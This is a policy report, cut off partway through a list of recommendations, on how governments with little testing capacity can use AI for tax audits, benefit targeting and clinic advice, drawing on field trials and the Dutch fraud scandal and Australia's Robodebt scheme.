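# Safe use of AI in tax, benefits and health administration by governments that cannot test it

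## What these systems do and why some governments cannot test them

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help administer taxes, welfare benefits and public health care. AI is software that uses patterns in data to produce predictions, text or actions. Its output can determine who is audited or what a family pays for health insurance. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 members with available data, most of them rich countries, use AI for some of this work.

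Poorer governments buy less AI than richer ones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) identifies about 1,600 purchases of AI for back-office work in low- and lower-middle-income countries and about 11,000 in high-income countries, based on a search of some six million public contracts. AI is still a small share of public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries, but the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* expects that share to grow. Many of these governments cannot check for themselves whether the product works.

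### Four kinds of system

A scoring formula turns facts about a person or household into a number that an office acts on. In benefits work, the usual formula is the proxy means test. Few poor families have payslips, so officials estimate what a household earns or consumes from things a visitor can see. In a made-up example, every household starts at 40 points, gains 15 for a metal roof and 25 for a motorbike, and loses 5 for each child. Households that score under 50 get the cash transfer. A family with a metal roof and three children scores 40 and qualifies. If it buys a motorbike, its score rises to 65 and it no longer qualifies. To set the weights, staff survey a few thousand households to measure what they consume, and a statistician finds the weights that best reproduce those measurements. The agency then applies the formula to everyone else. Kenya sets some health insurance premiums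 with a formula of this kind, and tax offices score returns in much the same way to choose whom to audit.

Much of what vendors sell as AI is statistics of this sort. The World Bank describes the proxy means test as a very simple AI model, and it finds that back-office systems in poorer countries are overwhelmingly predictive, meaning that they estimate a quantity or a category from past records. This helps a buyer with few staff, because anyone with a spreadsheet can recompute a short formula and see why a family was turned down. A vendor who calls such a formula too complex to disclose is probably protecting a business interest. Some scoring models are harder to read, such as one that researchers tried in Bangladesh, which used more than 1,500 features of people's phone use.

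Record linkage software matches entries in different databases that appear to refer to the same person. A benefits agency may want to know whether the Fatima Begum on its widows' pension list is the F. Begum who owns a car. Without a shared identity number, the software compares names, birth dates and addresses, gives each pair of entries a similarity score, and treats pairs above a cut-off as one person. Lowering the cut-off catches more real matches but also merges the records of more strangers. *From promise to practice*, by the IGC, a research centre that works with governments in developing countries, lists cleaning and linking records among the low-risk uses of AI. That seems right when a clerk uses the matches to tidy a register. But when a match can lead to someone losing a benefit, as in the Indian state of Telangana, the software should be classed with fraud detection, for which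 the IGC demands much stronger safeguards.

A language-model assistant answers questions in ordinary words, using a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to produce more of it. A nurse in a clinic without a doctor might type in a child's symptoms and read back possible causes and next steps. No one can check the answer by recomputing a short formula. The same question can bring different answers on different days, and a new version of the model may respond differently from the old one. The World Bank also warns that such a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks much like it. In the Bank's survey of governments, more than three quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income respondents named weak AI capability in local languages as an important barrier.

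An AI agent is a language model that takes actions in other software. If a widow has moved to another district, an assistant would draft a reply to her, while an agent could open her file, check her identity, look her up in other registers and then change or stop her payment. The World Bank expects shared digital registers to make this possible. It ranks agents as the most demanding kind of AI to run, because an agency has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, what record of its actions it must leave and what happens when it fails. Citizens will also use their own agents to deal with government. When researchers for the Bank tried automated agents on government websites across 166 countries, the results depended mostly on how each site was built.

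### Exclusion errors, inclusion errors and wrongful flags

Suppose a village has twenty households, four of them poor, and a cash programme has money for four. A proxy means test selects four households, but only two of them are poor.

| | Formula says poor | Formula says not poor |
|---|---|---|
| Household is poor (4) | 2 rightly helped | 2 exclusion errors |
| Household is not poor (16) | 2 inclusion errors | 14 rightly refused |

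An exclusion error occurs when a system classes a person who should receive help as ineligible. An inclusion error occurs when it classes an ineligible person as eligible. "Wrongful flag" is a broader term for any case in which a system marks an eligible or compliant person as ineligible or suspect. It covers the two excluded households in the village as well as an honest shopkeeper whom a tax model marks as suspect.

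Statisticians call a wrongful flag a false positive. The term causes confusion because its meaning depends on what the tool looks for. A false positive is a person wrongly suspected of fraud if the tool is a fraud detector, but a household wrongly selected for help, also called an inclusion error, if the tool is a poverty formula. A ministry that asks a vendor for "the false positive rate" should say which mistake it means.

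Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The formula in the table is right about 16 of the 20 households, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 80 percent accuracy. A rule that refused everybody would be right just as often, because only four of the 20 are poor. Recall, the share of poor households that the formula finds, is more useful, and here it is two out of four.

Real programmes do about as badly. The World Bank describes a trial in Bangladesh, where a cash programme was aimed at the poorest 21 percent of households. Researchers measured consumption in 5,000 households, built their models on one part of the sample and tested them on the other. The proxy means test identified 52 percent of the poor households and the model that used phone records identified 32 percent, compared with 21 percent for a random draw. Because the programme has as many places as there are poor households,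 each poor household it misses is replaced by one that is not poor. Under the phone method, 68 percent of the money went to ineligible households. The researchers argue that phone data is cheaper, since a proxy means test requires a visit to every household, and that the savings could go into larger transfers. The Bank agrees about the cost but wants better accuracy before anyone prefers the phone method.

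Even a low error rate can affect many people. Suppose a benefits ministry has a million claimants, nearly all of them entitled to what they receive. If a review system wrongly flags one in a hundred of those entitled claimants, a single run puts close to 10,000 people at risk of losing their income. According to the World Bank, a system the Dutch tax administration used to detect welfare fraud wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people between 2015 and 2019, disproportionately people from migrant backgrounds. Some went bankrupt, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021.

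### Evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity is the staff, data, money and legal access a government needs to find out for itself how well an AI system works. Without it, the ministry in the example would learn of its wrongful flags from complaints, if at all.

To test these systems, a government first needs people who can question a vendor's claims. The World Bank thinks governments often misjudge which skills they lack, and that they rarely need staff who can train models but badly need staff who understand how an office works, can judge a supplier's promises, and can keep a system in step with changing policy. Rigid job grades and compressed pay scales make such people hard to recruit and keep. Hiring an outside evaluator helps only if the evaluator runs its own tests. *Governing AI* (2026), by IDinsight, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, argues that an evaluator who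 merely repeats the vendor's figures is worse than none, because officials then trust those figures more than they should.

Those people need trustworthy records of the right answer, which specialists call ground truth. Showing that the Bangladesh formula missed half the poor required first establishing who was poor, which took 5,000 household visits. A ministry's own files seldom provide ground truth. They show whom the office paid, refused or investigated, so a model can match them closely by repeating the office's old mistakes. Caseworkers can instead decide a sample of cases by hand for comparison with the model's results, but the World Bank notes that this takes considerable time and subject expertise, and an overstretched agency is short of both.

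Testers may also need legal access to details of how the vendor built the system and what data it used, which some procurement rules restrict. IDinsight points out that a government can store every record within its borders and still depend on a model it cannot inspect.

Someone must also have the power to refuse the purchase or leave the contract later. The World Bank describes how governments lose this power before they have signed anything. A low-cost pilot or a donor-funded package arrives outside the normal purchasing process. The system builds up logs, settings and connections to other databases, and by the time a formal contract is offered, switching to another supplier has become expensive. Technical staff may foresee this but be unable to prevent it if they have no say over purchases.

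The record of richer governments suggests that money alone does not supply these things. Most OECD countries fund AI projects, but the OECD finds that only 14 of 36 require a risk assessment before a system goes live, 11 conduct audits afterwards, and 10 report any measurement of impact. Those figures do not include the United States, but *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a similar gap at the US tax agency, which has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some. More funding can pay for a household survey or another analyst, but it cannot add a right of inspection to a signed contract or give the analyst the authority to delay a launch that a minister has already announced.

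### What governments reported in 2026

The World Bank sent its survey to authorities in 129 economies, and 57 answered the core questions, which went to digital ministries or their equivalents. Only 12 of the 57 were low-income and 12 were lower-middle-income, so one country moves the result for either group by about eight percentage points. The governments also reported on themselves, and those that never replied may well be less equipped than those that did. The percentages are therefore rough and possibly make governments look better equipped than they are.

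No low-income economy had official licences for generative AI, which produces text or images. Four lower-middle-income countries, a third of that group, had licences for whole organisations. Across both groups, 17 percent had formal guidelines on how civil servants may use such tools and 48 percent were still drafting them. Among richer respondents, 54 percent had guidelines. Of the poorer respondents, 80 percent had either no mechanism for judging how AI performs or only a basic one, which tracks the rollout and counts usage but would not detect exclusion errors. Low- and middle-income governments most often named data, budgets and talent as barriers.

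Public employees may use AI even when their ministry has no licences for it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, found that 68 percent had used generative AI at work. In the European Union, 65 percent had used it, while 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI. When staff use free public tools, they can put tax records and case files into systems that the ministry never vetted and that leave it no audit trail.

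### Three stages of readiness

The World Bank sorts agencies into three stages and advises each on how much to attempt. Agencies at the early stage still work partly on paper and have weak oversight. The Bank recommends that they adopt existing tools, either general ones for low-risk jobs such as drafting and translation, or proven products for one specific workflow. It recommends limiting customised systems to targeted pilots.

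A "connected" agency has established administrative systems and some capacity for oversight. The advice for such an agency is to adapt an outside model or method to the government's own data, as with risk scores for tax audits. Only an "advanced" agency, with broad skills, well-governed shared data and robust legal controls, should consider building complex models from scratch, and then only for a few strategic purposes such as a national language model. Even for an advanced agency, adapting remains the default for many high-value uses.

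The stages apply to agencies rather than whole countries, because tax administrations tend to have better data than, say, local service offices. In South Africa, for example, the revenue service says it has used AI for a decade (Whitehead, 2026, *SARS Says Decade of AI Use Offers Lessons*), while the wider government is only now moving from exploring AI to using it at scale.

Under this scheme, the least prepared agencies should buy finished products, which the World Bank says usually bring less control and less transparency about performance. Its examples of proven products for these agencies include tools for processing tax returns and medical images. An agency may be able to run such tools years before it can test them, and their mistakes harm citizens far more than a clumsy translation does.

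### Who can see what

A claimant from one of the two poor households that the village formula missed knows how little the family lives on, but often cannot see the score or the weights behind the refusal. The ministry has the score and the programme's totals, though the official at the counter may see only a yes or a no. The vendor, which may be a company, a consortium or a charity working for a donor, has the code and the logs but no record of what this family consumes. It also has an interest in protecting its contract.

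A donor that paid for the system learns mostly what the ministry and the vendor choose to report. Some outside bodies try to strengthen the ministry itself. Development Gateway's *Introducing the Optimizing African Revenue Authorities for Responsible AI Adoption Project* (2026), for example, announces joint work with the African Tax Administration Forum to build tax authorities' skills and systems. An auditor sees only what its mandate and the vendor's contract allow. A court sees only the cases people bring, and may struggle to say who is answerable, since the World Bank finds no clear rule for dividing responsibility among the developer, the vendor, the agency and the official who used the output. None of them can tell from the files that the formula was wrong about this family, because finding that out requires someone to visit the house and measure what the family consumes.

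## Choosing which tasks to give to AI

A government that cannot test an AI system can still decide whether to use it for a task and in what role. The same software might draft a letter for a clerk to correct, put cases in order, recommend a decision or carry it out. A mediocre model does much more harm when it stops payments than when it drafts letters.

### Four questions about a mistake

To sort a proposed use, an official can imagine that the system gets one person's case wrong, and ask:

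1. How bad is the mistake for that person?
2. Can the office undo it?
3. Would anyone notice?
4. Does the office have a fallback procedure, meaning staff who can do the work by other means with the system off?

When a mistake would be mild, the office can start using the tool, have staff check samples of its output and measure whether it saves work. When a mistake would be serious, the system should not make decisions that take something from a person, such as stopping a benefit or raising a charge, but it may suggest cases for an official to examine. If a serious mistake would also be permanent or hard to notice, the office should first test the system on local cases, even if it will only make suggestions. An office without a fallback procedure should wait, because it would have no other way to do the work if it had to switch the system off.

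| Use | How bad? | Can the office undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Fallback | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic adviser | From a wasted test to a death | Sometimes not | Rarely, since patients also get worse for other reasons | The health worker's own judgement, and referral | Second opinion, after a local test |
| Tax audit selection | An honest firm bears the cost of an audit, or an evader escapes one | Mostly | The honest firm would, but nobody sees the evader | Inspectors choose the cases | Ranking cases for inspectors |
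| Benefit chatbot | An eligible person never applies | Only if the person asks again in time | Rarely | Counter and telephone line | Explaining rules and forms, without ruling on anyone's eligibility |
| Automatic benefit suspension | A family loses its income | The money, but not an eviction or missed meals | The family would at once, the ministry only if complaints get through | Caseworkers, if the ministry still has enough | None, though a flag can send the file to a caseworker |

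Automatic suspension of payments is the least suitable of these tasks, usually because the fallback is inadequate. In the example of the ministry with a million claimants, one run produces nearly 10,000 wrongful flags. If a caseworker needs two hours to reopen each file, check it and restart the payment, correcting them takes about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for twelve people. A ministry that bought the system because it was short of caseworkers will not have twelve available for this work.

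Giving the same software a different task can make it much safer. If a ministry uses record linkage to compare its pension list with a car register and stop payments, a widow who shares a name with a car owner can lose her income. If the ministry instead compares the pension list with the death register to find widows who have never claimed, a false match means it sends an unnecessary letter.

Internal paperwork is the usual place to begin. The IGC gives the example of Zambia's statistics agency, where staff use 300-page manuals to turn people's descriptions of their work into job and industry codes. The researchers ran a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, on descriptions that experts had already coded. It did better than the human coders on industries and broad occupations, and the researchers estimate that it could save about 130 workdays a year. The agency could test this easily because it already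 had the experts' codes.

Other internal systems allocate scarce resources. The World Bank describes one in Kenya that assigns more than 10,000 court cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, with court officers making the final choice. It also describes one in Sierra Leone that plans medicine supplies and raised access to essential medicines by 19 percent. But back-office systems are not always low-risk. The Dutch fraud detector also ran in a back office, where the families it flagged could not see it.

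### The case for going ahead

Governments that apply the four questions strictly will keep AI out of much of the work where poor countries most need help. The argument for using AI there anyway is that the people who do this work now also make serious mistakes that nobody notices, and that delay harms people too.

The most troubling figures are in health care. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 3.9, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system, which suggests that poor care is a problem as well as lack of care. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and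 colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed care plans that community health workers in two Nigerian clinics had written unaided, and found an error in 64 percent of them.

Lost revenue also causes deaths, but less directly. *Fraud Detection Under Limited State Capacity* (Czajka, Sarr and Stein, 2024) puts average tax revenue at 12.8 percent of GDP in low-income countries and 32.2 percent in high-income ones. Tax officials in many African countries choose for themselves whom to audit. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018) notes that this lets them use what they know about a firm, but risks misjudgement, bias and corruption.

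This argument is right that a new system should be judged against the present office. Requiring it never to fail would rule out the present office too. But the poor record of human officials does not show that a particular system does better, and a weak government will take longer to notice if it does worse. A badly chosen cut-off also affects every claimant in the country at once, whereas a careless inspector misjudges only their own cases. Field trials are needed to measure how often AI does better than officials, and there are now several.

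### Property values and tax audits in Senegal

Two experiments in Senegal compared formulas with tax officials and got opposite results.

The formula did better than staff judgement in Dakar, the capital, where the annual property tax depends on what a building would rent for and almost nobody records rents. For *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) worked with the tax administration on the city's first digital property census. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, containing 41,609 plots, into two equal groups. In one group, temporary field staff estimated each property's rental value themselves, after talking to the occupants if they could. In the other, the staff entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the state of the fence, and a formula combined these with the location and a satellite measurement of the built area. The researchers also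 calculated the values that a shorter formula would have given using only location and total floor area.

To check who was right, licensed assessors, who charge ten times the field staff's daily fee, valued 4,916 properties across the city. The final comparison used 2,289 of these. The longer formula cut the average gap between the recorded value and the assessor's value by 45 percent, and the shorter one cut it by 56 percent, although the shorter one had fitted the assessors' data slightly less well beforehand. Field staff had recorded some features wrongly, and the shorter formula did not use those features.

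The officials' values were arbitrary as well as inaccurate, with about a third of the variation in their errors depending on which official visited. They undervalued expensive buildings so heavily that the most valuable fifth of properties faced an effective tax rate of 1.7 percent, when the tax code implies 8.6 percent. The cheapest fifth faced 3.8 percent, when the code implies 4.4 percent. The shorter formula would have raised the rate on the most valuable fifth to 6.6 percent. Bribery does not seem to have been the main cause, because the same staff also undervalued expensive houses when they saw only photographs and had no owner to deal with. Taxpayers had no general objection to the formula.

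The comparison favours the formulas because the researchers used the assessors' values both to build and to judge them. The formulas still did better when the researchers tested them on properties left out of the calculation and when they rebuilt them from survey data. For the cheapest properties, however, officials were less likely than the formula to set a value too high. If the government wants above all to avoid overcharging poor owners, Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to officials and using the short formula for the rest.

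In the audit experiment, by contrast, inspectors chose better than the algorithm. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, had tax inspectors choose half of Senegal's annual audit programme and used a transparent risk score to choose the other half. Audits chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place. They detected 47 percent less evasion, returned less for their cost and did not reduce corruption. An earlier version of the study, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021), suggests one reason is that the inspectors picked larger firms, where the same rate of evasion brings in bigger fines. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

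Knebelmann and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the data available for each formula. The Dakar formula learned from thousands of professional valuations. Nobody had a comparable list of how much tax each firm had evaded, so the audit score followed international practice instead. The people whose judgement was compared with the formulas also differed in skill. The census staff were temporary workers with four days' training, while the audit inspectors were skilled officials who knew their firms. Tax evasion is also harder to detect than floor area is to measure, because firms that evade tax try to look ordinary. An official who wants to replace human judgement should therefore find out how good that judgement is and whether correct answers exist for a model to learn from.

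### Why an accurate model can change nothing

An accurate model may still bring the public no benefit. In India, some firms exist only on paper and sell invoices that let others claim tax credits. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, trained a model to identify these firms using several years of tax returns from one state. The model was accurate in simulation and also in the field, where officials inspected firms it had flagged. But the inspections did not significantly increase cancelled registrations or tax recovered, compared with a random group of firms that the researchers had kept back from inspection.

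An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a model flags 200 firms as bogus, and 160 of them are, which is an excellent score. Inspectors visit a random half, which contains 80 bogus firms, and the department cancels 50 of their registrations. It cancels 48 in the other half through its ordinary work. The model and the inspections have added two cancellations, which measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal.

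Barwahwala and colleagues give two reasons for their result. One is selection bias. *Who's bogus? (2018)*, which describes a model for tax returns in Delhi, explains that the records show which firms inspectors have caught, but a firm they have not caught may be honest or bogus. A model that learns from past catches may mostly find the kinds of firms that inspectors would have reached anyway. The other reason is friction between the model and the department's existing systems. Even when a prediction is correct, the department must follow its procedures before it can cancel a registration or collect any money. The World Bank sees the same difficulty in the Amazon, where satellites detect illegal clearing faster than underfunded agencies can act on it.

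The IGC credits similar tools in India with raising auditors' hit rate, the share of inspected firms found to be breaking the rules, by 15 percentage points. But the trial by Barwahwala and colleagues shows that greater accuracy may not bring in any more revenue. The IGC's evidence from Ecuador is more persuasive because it measures tax collected. A model there identified ghost firms and their clients, which helped auditors choose cases and led to an 81 percent increase in additional taxes collected. A plausible reason is that the clients were real businesses with money to pay, while a firm that exists only on paper may have nothing to seize. Detection also led directly to payment in France, where the government searched aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools. The World Bank reports that the project recovered about €10 million in property taxes at first and €40 million after it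 expanded nationwide and to other kinds of construction.

A tax office can also choose a better quantity for the model to predict. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) uses Pakistani income tax returns to estimate the revenue each possible audit would recover at once, its effect on the tax that person pays in later years, and its cost. A model built this way could select a smaller evader who will pay ahead of a flagrant one who never will.

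A simpler alternative to all of these is to use information the office already receives. Large Senegalese firms must send the tax administration a yearly list of the suppliers they paid. If a supplier's clients together report paying it more than it declares as revenue, it has under-reported, and the office can detect this with addition alone. But when Czajka and colleagues digitised 6,706 of these lists, they found that 88.6 percent of the firms had misreported at least once, mostly by leaving out the suppliers' identity numbers, without which nobody could match the lists to tax returns.

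The researchers then ran an experiment across the 3,487 firms that had misreported. The administration emailed and then phoned a random group of them to restate the rules, point out the errors and ask for corrections. The share of suppliers with a valid identity number rose by 52 percent, and the new lists exposed $145.5 million in unreported revenue, about 0.5 percent of Senegal's GDP. The effect on tax collected was simulated, not measured. The simulation suggests that auditing the 200 largest under-reporters would at least double what audits collect, and that the campaign and the audits together would return more than nine times their cost. Even if the true return is a fraction of that, a tax office would do well to try such emails and calls before it buys an audit model, which would need the identity numbers anyway.

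### Finding poor households

The best result in benefits work came in an emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash quickly but had no register of who was poor. Emily Aiken and colleagues helped it combine satellite images with phone metadata, which records when and how people use their phones but not what they say. The Novissi programme scored every mobile subscriber in the country and used mobile money to pay those the model ranked poorest. According to the World Bank, this reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with choosing recipients by area. The gain over that crude method was modest, but the programme achieved it without household visits, which were impossible at the time.

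Later tests were less encouraging. In Afghanistan, researchers checked whether phone records could identify the households that a government anti-poverty programme had found eligible. *Poverty Mapping (2026)*, a review of such methods, reports that the best result, an AUC of 0.78, came from combining phone and survey data. This means that, given a random eligible household and a random ineligible one, the model ranks the eligible one higher 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

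In the Bangladesh trial, Aiken and colleagues compared a model based on phone data with a proxy means test based on a survey of household assets. The phone model identified only 32 percent of the poor, compared with 52 percent for the survey. The researchers could not link phone records to 6 percent of households, and only 45 percent of households thought the phone method was fair. The evidence from Togo comes from a different comparison, so it does not show that governments should use phone data to score people in ordinary times.

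Both methods should also have to beat paying everyone. Suppose a district has 100 households, 21 of them poor, and a budget of $2,100. The figures below use the accuracy found in Bangladesh and leave out the cost of choosing recipients.

| Method | Payment | Money reaching the 21 poor households | Poor households left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | $21 to all 100 | $441 | 0 |
| Phone data | $100 to 21 | about $670 | about 14 |
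| Asset survey | $100 to 21 | about $1,090 | about 10 |

Unless it is very expensive, a household survey gets more money to the poor than either phone data or a universal payment. The visits could use up about 38 percent of the budget before phone data, even if it were free, delivered as much to the poor, and about 60 percent before a universal payment did. A universal payment reaches the ten poor families whom the survey misses and gives nobody a score to appeal against, but it gives each family only about a fifth as much. Which is better depends on whether $21 would help, and that is a political judgement that accuracy figures cannot settle. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems (2026)* reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests, yet few researchers have compared spending on better targeting with spending on the payments themselves.

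Another alternative is community selection, in which villagers rank their neighbours by need. They know things that no survey records, and they can see at once when a poor family is missing from the list. But local elites may steer the money to their friends. *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance (2022)* proposes combining community rankings with a formula. Some communities rank their households, and a statistician finds the formula weights that best reproduce those rankings, adjusting for favouritism by local elites. The programme then applies the formula to everybody. The weights reflect what villagers regard as poverty, and the formula is still short enough to publish.

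### Advice in clinics

Trials in clinics remain rare. The World Bank cites a March 2026 literature search that found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 had tested a frontline care tool with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting, and 17 of those measured the tool's causal effect on health, quality of care or cost.

Agweyu and colleagues ran the largest recent trial in 16 clinics of a private network, Penda Health, in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use an assistant based on the language model GPT-4o and 51 to use the same records system without it. The assistant read officers' notes as they worked and gave advice and warnings. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients, followed them for 14 days and had experts judge whether the treatment had failed.

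Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of the patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0 percent of the others. The officers and clinics in the two groups differed somewhat, and after adjusting for this the researchers estimate a small benefit, which may well be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. The trial also cannot rule out rare harms, because detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

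The assistant did improve the records. Expert reviewers of 2,000 visits more often found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had it. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits in the same network, which Devex describes, had reported 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, but reviewers had judged those errors from the written record. A minister who read those results would have expected healthier patients, but the randomised trial did not find that patients were healthier.

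Part of the reason is that officers often did not fully follow the advice. Experts examined 1,000 of the most urgent warnings and judged 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in about a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter, which means a good deal of sound advice never reached the patient. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72 percent of the cases.

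Abaluck and colleagues checked GPT-4's advice against a physician's examination of the patient as well as the notes. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw patients over 660 visits. The worker wrote a care plan, received comments from GPT-4 and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, so that no one's care depended on the model, and afterwards rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia provided a further check.

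The workers said the tool helped them give better care in 95 percent of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in more than half. The physicians saw little difference. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from about 38 percent, but the number of useless tests rose from about 8 to 10 per 100 patients, and errors in diagnosis did not fall. The workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. In this case, having a person review the output did not filter out the bad advice.

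Academic physicians who read only the written notes for 59 of the patients judged the tool more favorably than the physicians who had met those patients. The share of plans in which the academics found errors was 16 percentage points lower with the tool, while the treating physicians saw no significant change. The academics may have better understood the long-term danger of untreated high blood pressure, or the treating physicians may have known which advice a patient would follow. The study does not show which explanation is correct. A vendor's panel of experts grading notes can therefore make a product look better than it would to a doctor who sees the patients.

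Much better models have come out since both trials, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that their result describes one moment. Better models will give better advice, but they may help less than hoped because some of the obstacles lie outside the model. When Abaluck and colleagues gave GPT-4 the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its comments improved, but closed only a small part of the gap between worker and physician. A better model also doesn't make a busy officer read a warning. The effect could be larger in public clinics with less supervision than these private ones, but nobody has yet shown whether it is.

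The obvious alternative to an AI assistant is another doctor. Abaluck and colleagues point to a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one physician to a public clinic improved both the quality of care and patients' health, which neither assistant has been shown to do. But a physician is far more expensive, and many districts have none to hire. The Kenyan assistant cost about four US cents per patient in model fees, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, though these figures exclude the cost of the records system, training and support. At that price, a health ministry with digital records could reasonably offer such a tool as a second opinion while continuing to measure its effects. The evidence does not justify funding the tool from the budget for staff, supervision or referrals.

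### Premiums, chatbots and suspensions

None of these trials covers a benefit chatbot, an automatic suspension or a health insurance premium set by formula, such as Kenya's. For these uses, an official has to compare the AI with the simpler alternative and has less evidence to go on.

The alternative to setting insurance premiums with a formula is to charge a flat fee. A flat fee is unfair because a street vendor pays as much as a shop owner, but the government doesn't have to tell them apart and can announce the fee on the radio. It can reduce the unfairness without scoring anyone by exempting groups it can already identify, such as people on an existing pension list. A formula is worth using only if it raises enough extra money, or charges enough poor families less, to make up for the families it overcharges and the cost of hearing their complaints.

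Instead of a chatbot, a ministry can offer a fixed menu of approved answers on the same phones. The menu gives everyone the same replies, and an official can read all of it in an afternoon. A language model is worth the extra risk where people ask questions that the menu does not cover, or cannot read and need to speak, provided that the model works in their language. Even then, the ministry can use the approved answers for questions about who qualifies and the model for the rest.

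A ministry can send a letter or visit the claimant while the payment continues, instead of suspending it automatically. Suppose the benefit is $20 a month and checking eligibility takes two months. If the claimant is ineligible, continuing to pay costs the ministry $40, some of which it may recover. If the claimant is entitled, suspending the payment first would take $40 from a household that was living on it.

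## Settling who has authority over a decision

Once a ministry has chosen a task for its software, it has to establish who may make the decision, by what method and under which law. Testing the software does not settle this, because its output can be right about a claimant's income even when the ministry has no power to act on it.

Authority over a decision can become unclear in several ways. The law may not permit the method, for example when a statute requires a claimant's actual income and the software uses an estimate. Two offices may claim the same power, as when the finance and benefits ministries set different cut-offs for a fraud score. A circular, an internal instruction to staff, may contradict a statute. If the statute gives claimants 90 days to renew their papers and a circular allows only 30, the vendor will probably program 30, because the circular is the document it received.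 A donor or vendor may choose the settings because nobody in government did. Staff may also disagree about whether the output is a decision or advice, so a caseworker may treat it as final when the programmer expected the caseworker to decide.

A system can also lose its authority after launch if the law changes. In 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments because it had not updated its automated system after parliament changed the law (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*).

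### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid benefits and ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-documented case of a system without legal authority. According to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

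The scheme relied on income averaging. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only a total for the year. The software spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. If they could not, it demanded repayment, and it could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

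Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total, and has no work for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports no income. The software averages the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight for which she claimed. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50, so the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 a fortnight and owes A$5,850 for the 13 fortnights, when she actually owes nothing.

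Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford argues in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that many benefit claimants do not. The department had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the claimant's agreement and other evidence, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Under Robodebt, an unexplained average was enough to create a debt. This moved the burden of proof to the claimant, who might have to find payslips from as far back as 2010.

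Government lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, wanted to use averaging. In November 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that this would not comply with the legislation, which required officials to consider what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. In February 2015 a briefing to ministers still said that the law would have to change. By 3 March, as Beach recounts, the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

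If Human Services had used a model that guessed each fortnight's earnings well, fewer people would have received false debts, but the scheme would still have been unlawful because a guess was not what the law required.

Several outside checks then failed to stop it. A tribunal that heard individual appeals repeatedly rejected averaging and in March 2017 explicitly found it unlawful, but the departments did not apply those rulings to other claimants. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials misled his office about the legal advice, and he concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process did not comply with the law.

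The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations. Several would force the question of authority into the open before a scheme starts:

- Every new policy proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law.
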